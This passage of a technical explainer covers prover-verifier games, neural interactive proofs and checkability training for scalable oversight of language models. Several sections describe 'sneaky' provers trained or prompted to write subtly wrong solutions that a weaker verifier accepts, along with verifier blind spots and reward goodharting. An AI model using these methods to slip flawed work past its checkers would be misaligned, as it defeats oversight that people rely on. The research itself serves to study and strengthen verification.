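| Find the plus | Further prover training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Find the plus | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

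The zeros make sense as specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, and Anil and colleagues use that term for the same figures elsewhere. They can't be precision in the usual sense, because a verifier with perfect recall accepts every true "yes", so with balanced questions at least half of what it accepts must be right. The cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim that an optimised prover made. They had learned to believe the prover, which worked in training because the prover was always honest.

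In the plus task, the game-trained prover and verifier learned a sensible protocol that no one had described to them. When the image contained a plus of the right colour, the prover sent its location. When it didn't, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

The figures for the plus task are a best case. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four runs with different random seeds. They also note that hard-to-find false proofs may still exist.

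Finding a verifier-first equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation, because each verifier update has to account for how the prover would respond. Anil and colleagues instead looked for Nash equilibria by updating the two networks in turn. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so one can find a Nash equilibrium first and then attack the frozen verifier to check whether the equilibrium is a good one.

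This brings back the coordination problem, and several of their training tricks address it. On the erasure channel, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, which they found especially helpful in stopping the verifier from ignoring the prover early on. On the plus task, they first trained the prover to answer the question itself, to about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would carry some information. Late in training, they instead gave the prover up to 15 updates at a time, which helped make nearly robust protocols fully robust.

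### When the prover also chooses the answer

In the 2021 game, the question has a fixed answer and the prover only argues for "yes". A language model that solves a maths problem writes the answer as well as the argument, so whether its claim is true depends on the answer it writes. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game by giving the prover two roles. In both, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the solutions should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

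The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is zero only if every correct solution it sees scores 1 and every incorrect one scores 0, and half of what it sees comes from each role. The prover's reward for one solution is $r(v,q)$, where $v$ is the score and $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues require two things of $r$:

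$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2,\qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2$$

Any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more. One reward that works is the score, with 2 added if the solution fits the role. A helpful prover then gets 2.3 for a correct solution with a score of 0.3, but only 0.9 for a wrong solution with a score of 0.9.

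They prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when, together with some sneaky prover, they form a verifier-leading equilibrium. It is easy to show that completeness and soundness imply an equilibrium. If the verifier is sound, every incorrect solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover can't raise its reward by switching to a different incorrect solution. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, and the verifier has no loss to reduce.

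For the other direction, we assume an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover were wrong on some problem, it could gain by switching to a correct solution. If it were right but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would not be zero. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to it. Each case contradicts our assumption, so the pair must be complete and sound.

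The proof needs strong assumptions. The prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, so it can solve every problem. Every problem must have at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss reaches zero at equilibrium. This is true if the verifier can be any function, but the game is meant for verifiers with limited abilities. In the extreme case, the verifier can only give every solution the same score, and its best choice is 0.5. The helpful prover then writes correct solutions, the sneaky prover writes incorrect ones, and no player can gain by changing strategy. This is a verifier-leading equilibrium, even though the verifier cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

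Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the theory exactly. Language models sample their outputs at random and can represent only some of the possible functions, and training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently. The researchers expect to reach an approximate, local one.

Other papers have reused the verifier-first design. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a model that generates answers commits to a threshold for accepting what search models bring it, then a helpful searcher and a sneaky one respond. The equilibria of this simplified game can be written down exactly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the equivalence to a game with a separate translator model.

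### What happens when the verifier can make mistakes

Both theorems depend on a verifier that can reach zero error. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, object that this gives up most of the power of interactive proofs. Their definition of a valid proof system lets the verifier reject a true claim with probability up to $\epsilon_c$ and accept a false one with probability up to $\epsilon_s$, however the prover behaves, as long as $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$.

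If $\epsilon_s$ must be zero, only problems in NP have valid proof systems. The coin test for non-squares doesn't qualify, because a lying prover passes one round half the time. The same limit applies to verifiers that toss no coins, because their soundness error is always zero in a valid proof system. The 2021 theorem assumes a perfect rule of this kind, so its guarantee covers only questions with certificates that the verifier can check without error.

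Hammond and Adam-Day then show that when the 2021 game allows errors, being a verifier-leading equilibrium can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid, even if some valid protocol accepts every true claim (Proposition 7).

Their example of a valid protocol that is not an equilibrium has four questions, numbered 0 to 3, and the answer is "yes" for the odd ones. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts 3. The prover can choose from only a few fixed strategies, one of which sends 1 for odd questions and 0 for even ones. With this strategy the protocol is valid, since true claims always pass and false ones pass at most 5/8 of the time, whichever strategy the prover uses. It is not an equilibrium because the prover does better with another strategy, which sends 2 on question 2 and so raises the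 chance of getting that false claim through from 3/8 to 5/8.

The paper's example for "not sufficient" doesn't work as printed. It assumes that only one of the prover's strategies ever gets question 3 accepted, but under the paper's definitions, another one does too. The intuition is still sound, because the verifier minimises its average loss over questions, while validity depends on the worst question.

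Suppose that 97% of questions are of a common type and 3% are rare. One rule errs 10% of the time on every question, so its two error rates add up to 0.2, and it is valid. Another rule never errs on common questions but errs 90% of the time on rare ones, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Its error rates on rare questions add up to 1.8, so it is invalid. But its average logarithmic loss is about 0.07, compared with about 0.11 for the valid rule, so a verifier that minimizes average loss picks the invalid rule.

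This can't happen with a perfect rule, because an average loss of zero means the loss is zero on every question that can come up. But every learned verifier makes some mistakes, and its average loss can be low even if it accepts almost any false claim on one type of question. The proof by Kirchner and colleagues also assumes zero loss, so it has the same gap.

Reaching the equilibrium would therefore not be enough to show that a real verifier is sound, even if training could find it. Hammond and Adam-Day propose games that score the verifier on its worst case and let it question the prover. Without such a change, evidence that a learned verifier is sound has to come from attacking it, as Anil and colleagues did, and weak attacks can miss ways to fool it.

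## Letting the verifier ask questions and consult several provers

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier cannot reply. In an interactive proof, the verifier can reply with unpredictable questions, which let it test some claims that no single message is known to prove.

### Why a conversation can prove more

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renumbering in one message, but no known method gives a short one-message proof for every pair that isn't isomorphic.

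Take two graphs on six points, one a ring of six and the other two separate triangles. Each has six lines, and every point has two neighbours, so simple counts don't separate them. A prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests the claim like this:

1. It tosses a coin in secret and picks the ring on heads and the triangles on tails.
2. It renumbers the points at random and sends the list of lines, for example 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2.
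3. The prover must say which graph the list came from. Here 1, 4 and 6 form a closed triangle, so the answer is the triangles.

A capable prover always answers correctly, because the two graphs differ. If both graphs are instead rings that differ only in their numbering, the claim is false and, as in the test for non-squares, the message carries no information about the coin. The prover's chance of passing every round then halves with each round, falling to $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, after ten. More generally, if a false claim passes each round with probability at most $q$, regardless of earlier rounds, it passes all $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$.

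The coin has to stay secret because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance and send it as one message. The conversation could then prove no more than that message could.

### One framework for many protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day describe protocols of this kind as messaging games. A game has players, channels, and a rule for who may speak in each channel at each moment. Players see only the messages in their own channels, and the game ends when the verifier sends its verdict. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier must aim for the correct verdict but be unable to reach it alone, each prover must be able to reach it alone, and the verifier's and provers' goals must conflict in at least some cases.

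| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can handle | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | One | One message | NP | No |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, one helpful and one not | One message, from either prover | MA | No |
| Debate | Two, arguing for opposing answers | Many rounds | PSPACE | No |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds | PSPACE | No |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two, with the same goal | Many rounds | NEXP | No |
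| Zero-knowledge version | One | Many rounds | PSPACE | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge version with two provers | Two, with the same goal | Many rounds | NEXP | Yes |

Each class in the fourth column contains the ones before it. MA is like NP, except that the verifier may toss coins while checking the certificate and may make occasional errors. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains problems whose certificates can be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. These classes assume ideal players, with provers of unlimited computing power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time. Trained networks may fall far short of this ideal.

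A second prover helps because the verifier can question the two separately, as a detective would question two suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand but can't talk during questioning, so the verifier can catch them when their answers conflict.

The zero-knowledge versions limit what the verifier learns beyond the answer. In the graph test, an honest verifier already knows the right reply to each question, but a dishonest one could send a third graph and learn from the reply which of the two it matches. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore add another verifier that tries to extract extra information and a simulator that tries to produce the same conversation without the prover. The prover's loss rises with the gap between real and simulated conversations, since a verifier can't have learned much from a conversation it could have made up. One use would be to stop customers from copying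 a model by questioning it.

### Merlin–Arthur classifiers

Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues designed the Merlin–Arthur classifier for sorting inputs into several classes. The verifier sees one feature of the input, such as a patch of a photograph, and names a class or answers "not sure". Either a helpful or an unhelpful prover chose the feature, and the verifier isn't told which. In Hammond and Adam-Day's formulation its loss is

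$$\mathcal{L}_v=-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{helpful}}\big[\log p_v(y)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unhelpful}}\big[\log\big(p_v(y)+p_v(0)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct class, 0 stands for "not sure", and $\gamma$ sets how much the unhelpful prover counts.

Suppose the verifier puts 70% on the correct class, 20% on "not sure" and 10% on a wrong class. Its loss is about 0.36 if the helpful prover chose the feature and about 0.11 if the unhelpful one did, because "not sure" is an acceptable answer to a misleading feature. The verifier does best if it names a class only when it sees a feature that the unhelpful prover couldn't have found in an input of another class. A photograph of a dog may contain a patch of fur that could belong to a cat, so fur alone should get "not sure".

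### When the computation consults people

Debate and the one-prover neural interactive proof both reach PSPACE, but they differ when part of the work depends on human judgement. Computer scientists model that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can inspect. Shamir's method for reaching PSPACE with one prover turns the whole computation into polynomials, which is impossible if a person supplies some of the steps. The theorem for debate still holds with an oracle, which is one reason safety researchers turned to debate.

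Debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore ask whether one prover is enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that it isn't in general, because if the result of a computation depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers change. Suppose a computation asks people 10,000 questions, and its result can change only if more than 1% of the answers do. The prover must then falsify more than 100 answers to force a wrong result. If the verifier asks a person 300 of the questions, chosen at random, it has less than a 5% chance of missing every false answer. With the same 1% threshold, 300 questions would also be enough to check a computation that asks a million.

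The verifier must also confirm that the prover's list of questions and answers leads to the claimed result, and that the computation would produce these questions. It can do both through further interactive proofs without reading the whole list. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could then adjust one part of the list to suit another. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each part at the start.

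Their most efficient protocol for robust computations needs a number of oracle queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers that can change without affecting the result. It is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Another protocol needs a single query but works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. One can convert a database into that form, but there is no reason to think human judgement has that form.

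The robustness condition is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. The verdict on that contract can depend on a single answer out of thousands, so it isn't robust. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. That protects against random human error, but a prover could still lie about every copy of one question, which would be a tiny share of all the answers. The method suits verdicts such as "at least 95% of the passages are acceptable", provided that the contract is not close to the threshold.

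### Training for the worst case

Because a low average loss can hide an invalid rule, Hammond and Adam-Day's neural interactive proof removes the average from the game. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and $\epsilon_s$ its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v=\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s,\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s$$

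so the prover wants true claims to pass and false ones to pass too. A rule that errs 10% of the time on every question now has a loss of 0.2, against 1.8 for one that errs only on rare questions but 90% of the time, so the verifier no longer prefers the second.

With these losses, Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a protocol is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium. This result depends heavily on how they define "approximate". They set the verifier's tolerance to the gap between the best achievable loss and 1, and a valid system is by definition one whose two errors add up to less than 1. The theorem mostly confirms that these losses are the right ones to minimize, and it doesn't make the equilibrium easier to find.

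Training a verifier to do well on average is enough to find a rule that does well in the worst case only if two conditions hold. The worst case in the data must resemble the true worst case, and the rule with the best average must also do nearly as well as possible on the worst example. The first condition may fail because a finite set of examples may not include the question that the verifier handles worst. Hammond and Adam-Day propose instead adding a player that searches for questions on which the verifier fails. This player must be able to produce any question, with its correct answer known.

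The other obstacle, which also affected the 2021 game, is the computation needed to correct each verifier update for the prover's reaction. The exact correction takes too much computation for a large network, and the approximations that take less don't always converge.

### Checking graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on graphs first. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, half of them isomorphic, and trained small networks by reinforcement learning to decide which pairs were isomorphic. The prover had a five-layer graph network and the verifier a two-layer one. A two-layer network could not distinguish the graphs in a large share of the non-isomorphic pairs, which limited what the verifier could achieve alone.

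With one prover and many rounds, the verifier learned to classify valid pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement. The successful prover and verifier found a simple method. The verifier names a random point in one graph, the prover names the corresponding point in the other, and the verifier checks whether the two look alike.

Unlike the coin test, which proves that graphs differ, this protocol has the prover argue that they match. A single message with the full renumbering would prove that, but each message in the experiment could name only a pair of points, so a one-message prover couldn't send it. The experiment therefore shows that questions help when messages are short, but it doesn't show networks learning to prove something outside NP.

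The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to follow the method. Accuracy also jumped once the training set reached 10,000 pairs. In the zero-knowledge version, raising the penalty for leaking information generally reduced the leakage.

### Checking code

The second experiment used language models and Python programming problems with human-written solutions. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day kept one correct solution and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into another, changing a median of seven characters. They kept a buggy version only if it still ran and failed at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover, with instructions to argue for the solution whether or not it was correct. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and was told that half of the solutions had bugs.

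Training ran for eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models held conversations, and the researchers kept those in which a model had earned its reward, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on all the conversations kept so far.

Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The one-prover and two-prover neural interactive proofs gained the most, about 11%. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test solution ten times and counted those that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover version did best.

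The comparison with a lone verifier overstates the protocols' advantage. The lone verifier rejected too much at first, and expert iteration made this worse because it trained only on cases the verifier had judged correctly, which were mostly rejections. Debate had the same problem, and a prover that only needed to point to one bug made it worse. Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct label in 80% of conversations at first, falling to none by the end. This made the lone verifier much more accurate. The protocols' average accuracy changed little, rising for some and falling for others, but every protocol improved on the worst-case measure.

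A prover that argues only for acceptance can also raise accuracy just by making an over-strict verifier accept more often. *When does debate help a weak judge* warns that a judge who hears only one side may agree more often, and that raw accuracy can hide whether the judge's mistakes are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections.

The conversations look little like the graph test. In one conversation after training, the verifier asks how a program handles ties, negative numbers, a running product and a one-element list. The prover replies each time that the code handles the case correctly, and the verifier accepts. A prover defending a buggy program could give the same replies. In the coin test, the verifier knows the answer to its own question and a lying prover can't work it out, but none of these four questions has that property.

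The training also departed from the theory. The experiments used neither the extra player that searches for failures nor the correction for the prover's reaction, so the models trained on average success. Hammond and Adam-Day say in their 2025 conference slides there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms".

### Questioning without training

Prompted models can also hold such conversations, as in the Prover–Verifier Deliberation method from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most suspicious. If challenged, the prover defends or changes its answer. After 12 turns without a verdict, the answer counts as rejected. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts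 it and the prover never changed it.

The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set from many fields.

| Prover | Verifier | Test | Share accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
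| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last Exam | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA, the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest in every pairing, although the gap was small for Flash-Lite. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than those it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. They call this reversal a warning sign that needs no ground truth, but detecting it requires comparing accuracies, which can't be done without the correct answers.

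More rounds don't reduce the error here the way they do in the graph test, because a verifier that doesn't know the relevant chemistry will probably miss the same mistake in every round.

A simpler method did about as well. Asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers gave 91.5% accuracy on 72% of questions. Deliberation with Haiku needed about three model calls but was less accurate. A stricter version that always began with a challenge reached 89.9% on 65% of questions with about six calls. The two methods caught different errors. The stricter version rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, and answers that passed both tests were right 96.3% of the time.

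### What training adds to prompting

Before any fine-tuning, Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier judged code more accurately with a prover than alone, at all three levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning under the interactive protocols mostly didn't change how accuracy was distributed across programs. They also cite work by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in which training the models to argue made the judge more accurate in debate but not when a single model argued for an assigned answer.

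Prompting also has a practical advantage, because Prover–Verifier Deliberation needs no labelled examples to run. But it works only for a prover that defends its honest best answer, as Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues later told the prover to defend wrong answers in two stress tests, and the verifier rejected most of them. Those provers were following an instruction and had no chance to learn which wrong arguments the verifier would accept.

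During training, a prover rewarded for acceptance will find its verifier's weak points, and a verifier that then trains on the resulting arguments can learn to reject them. Hammond and Adam-Day's provers were trained to win acceptance for buggy code as well as correct code, so their verifiers got some of this practice, but only over eight rounds and with arguments of at most 150 words.

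## Training a language model in helpful and sneaky roles

Checkability training, which Kirchner and colleagues published in July 2024, alternates between training a small verifier and a much larger prover, so the verifier gets practice against deception in every round. A run goes like this:

1. Split the training problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover.
2. Sample solutions from the untrained prover and label each one by its final answer.
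3. Train a fresh verifier on solutions to its own half of the problems.
4. Freeze the verifier and train a fresh prover on the other half, picking the helpful or sneaky role at random each time.
5. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
6. Sample new solutions from this prover in both roles, add them to the verifier's data, and return to step 3.

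The verifier goes first, as in the equilibrium theorem, but it can't be trained on the prover's response in advance. It learns only from tricks that worked in earlier rounds, so training needs several rounds.

### Problems and models

The problems are grade-school word problems with known answers. In one, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. If Aliya is 3, the father is 45. Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 problems written by ChatGPT so that training wouldn't be limited by a shortage of examples. Some of the new answers may be wrong, but verifiers trained on the synthetic problems had similar test accuracy to those trained on the real ones.

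The split keeps the prover and verifier from training on the same problems. Otherwise, the verifier could memorise the answers to the prover's problems and score solutions without checking the reasoning.

A solution's label depends only on its final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step is labeled "correct" in the training data.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) used a prover and a verifier from the GPT-4 family. The prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. Both had also been lightly trained on written mathematics, including human-written derivations. Starting from models without that extra training gave similar dynamics.

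### The verifier's phase

The verifier reads a problem $x$ and a solution $z$ and returns a score $V(x,z)$, which can be any number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct ($z^+$) and one incorrect ($z^-$):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, without which the loss would favour the wrong ranking.) If the correct solution scores 1.2 and the incorrect one 0.2, the first term is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is about 1.31.

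The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for one problem would leave it unchanged. The second term keeps the scores from drifting in this way by pulling them towards zero. An ordinary loss computed on each solution separately worked about as well in preliminary experiments, and Kirchner and colleagues chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience.

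In round 0, the verifier trains only on solutions from the untrained prover, which makes enough natural mistakes to supply the incorrect ones. In later rounds, solutions from the trained provers replace some of these. Each earlier round contributes an equal share, half correct and half incorrect. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same in every round.

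Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the mixture of solutions changes. The sneaky prover must find a new trick from scratch, against a verifier trained on its earlier ones. The number of training steps this takes can therefore be compared across rounds as a rough measure of the verifier's progress.

### One prover with two prompts

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. Both prompts ask for a detailed explanation of every step, followed by the answer. The sneaky prompt also asks for "a subtle flaw that changes the solution", supposedly to help the user study. It warns that the model will receive negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer doesn't change.

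The prover trains with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. A small penalty keeps the prover's outputs close to those of the original model.

Kirchner and colleagues compared three rewards. The first, signed relative convincingness, uses the relative score $V'$, which is the verifier's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

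$$R_{\mathrm{SRC}}=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

Correct solutions fit the helpful role and wrong ones fit the sneaky role. The second reward, correctness-gated convincingness, is the score $V$ if the solution fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. The third reward is $V$ alone, with no roles.

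Suppose a batch contains four solutions with an average score of 0.6. The table shows each solution's reward if a helpful prover wrote it and if a sneaky prover wrote it.

| Solution | Score $V$ | Signed relative: helpful | Signed relative: sneaky | Correctness-gated: helpful | Correctness-gated: sneaky | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.8 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.8 | −2 | 1.8 |
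| B, correct | 0.4 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.4 |
| C, wrong | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D, wrong | −1.0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The first reward departs from the equilibrium theorem, which requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any that doesn't. Under this reward, a helpful prover earns −1 for solution B, which is correct but unconvincing, and −0.6 for solution C, which is wrong but convincing. The second reward meets the theorem's requirement, apart from the range of the scores, but worked less well in training.

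The sneaky columns suggest why. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover gains a full point by writing solution D, which is wrong and fools nobody, instead of either correct solution, so the quickest way to raise its reward is to be wrong. Under signed relative convincingness, every solution with a below-average score gets −1, so a wrong answer is rewarded only if it is also convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put convincingness ahead of fitting the role.

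Their correctness-gated runs are consistent with this. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its convincingness rose slowly. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5. The comparison between the two rewards isn't entirely fair, because they tuned the mixture of earlier solutions for signed relative convincingness and reused it for the correctness-gated reward.

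Kirchner and colleagues call training for convincingness alone "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added a balanced sample of its solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse, so a verifier can become harder to fool without any sneaky role. But they didn't find enough evidence that this training made solutions easier for people to judge.

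### What changes from round to round

In the main run, both roles became steadily more convincing within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but dipped towards the end of the round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, though this took more steps each time. The helpful prover also became more accurate over the rounds, but later rounds lasted longer, so part of that gain may come from extra training.

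OpenAI uses the problem about Shawna's father to show how the sneaky solutions changed. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. Anyone who checks the multiplication will notice the error. In round 3, it works out Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Aliya is 3, not 5.

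Training also changed the helpful solutions. The untrained model went straight to the two multiplications, while the trained model restated each fact from the question before using it, so a reader could check one step at a time.

### When the roles are easy to tell apart

The verifier may learn to recognize which role wrote a solution instead of whether the solution is correct. Suppose that 90% of the helpful solutions and 10% of the sneaky ones are correct. If the two roles write in different styles, a verifier that accepts the helpful style and rejects the sneaky one is right 90% of the time without checking any mathematics. A sneaky prover that learns to write in the helpful style will then get all its solutions accepted.

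A style that gives away the prover's role is the kind of "tell" that Anil and colleagues worried about in their 2021 game. Balancing the data between correct and incorrect solutions doesn't solve this problem, because most of the correct solutions still come from the helpful role.

To look for the problem, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess whether each solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role, repeating this for every 400 steps of prover training. With signed relative convincingness, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but did little better than chance throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, it could easily tell the roles apart throughout training.

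They suspect that solutions written after the roles have separated don't help make the verifier robust. The first reward may prevent this separation because it gives the sneaky prover credit only for solutions that the verifier scores above average, which keeps its style close to that of correct solutions. They didn't test this explanation directly.

### How small the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's size by the computation used in its initial training, as a fraction of the computation used in the prover's. The training dynamics stayed much the same for verifiers between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's size.

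When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with several sentences offering to define "useful concepts" and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to judge the mathematics, in which case it gives high scores for reasons unrelated to correctness.

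A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. The prover reached high accuracy, but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, so it keeps finding new ways to fool the verifier.

These limits are uncertain. The researchers tuned the mixture for a verifier one thousandth the prover's size and used it for all the others, and they say better settings might have made training work at the largest and smallest sizes. For this reward, they report no verifiers between one sixtieth of the prover's size and equal to it, so training could stop working anywhere in that range.

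### Signs that a run is going wrong

Several of these failures show up during training, before anyone tests the finished models:

- **The sneaky prover doesn't need more steps.** If the verifier is improving, each round should take longer than the last.
- **A tiny classifier can still identify the roles in late rounds.** The verifier is probably relying on style.
- **Solutions fill up with repetition or irrelevant text.** The verifier may be too small to judge the mathematics.
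- **Verifier scores rise while accuracy falls.** The prover has found something that the verifier wrongly rewards. A small dip at the end of a round is normal, but a collapse isn't.
- **Solutions grow towards the length limit.** Kirchner and colleagues saw this in a model trained only for correct answers, whose accuracy dropped sharply when its solutions reached the limit.
- **The sneaky prover stops fooling the verifier while the helpful prover is still usually wrong.** OpenAI treats a sneaky prover that can no longer convince the verifier as the end of training, but the cause may be a sneaky prover that isn't learning.

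### Reproductions and variants

The last pattern appeared in an open-model reproduction. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 as the verifier, on 16,000 problems. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so it could avoid that answer without solving the problem, and they rescaled the verifier's scores to a standard spread. They found training too slow without these changes.

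As in the original experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy started to fall partway through a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to catch up within eight passes through the data, so the researchers stopped training. By then the helpful prover answered only 22.3% of test problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the same model trained only on correctness. It had started at 9.6%, so it was far less skilled at the outset than OpenAI's prover. The verifier also had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, though this ratio isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's ratios, which are based on computation. In a preliminary test of the researchers' main method, a smaller verifier with 0.5 billion parameters brought little visible improvement in legibility.

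That method freezes a solver trained for correctness and trains a translator to rewrite its solutions, with a sneaky version of the translator as the adversary. The verifier trains on a mixture of data that gives each round twice the weight of the one before, rather than equal weight. With four rounds in the mixture, the latest supplies just over half of the data.

The reward also has to change, because the faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. If the translator's solution scores above average, its reward is $v'$ when the solver is right and $-v'$ when the solver is wrong, where $v'$ is the rescaled margin above average. The reward is −2 if the solution scores below average or the translator changes the answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator therefore does best with a solution that is barely more convincing than average. This discourages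 highly convincing errors but doesn't teach the translator to make errors easy to spot.

Kim and Lee ran this for eight rounds and report stable training, with solutions that generally became shorter and better structured. But their own example suggests that shorter solutions may not be easier to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. By round 8, the faithful translator works out 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same step and answers 126, so the reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people.

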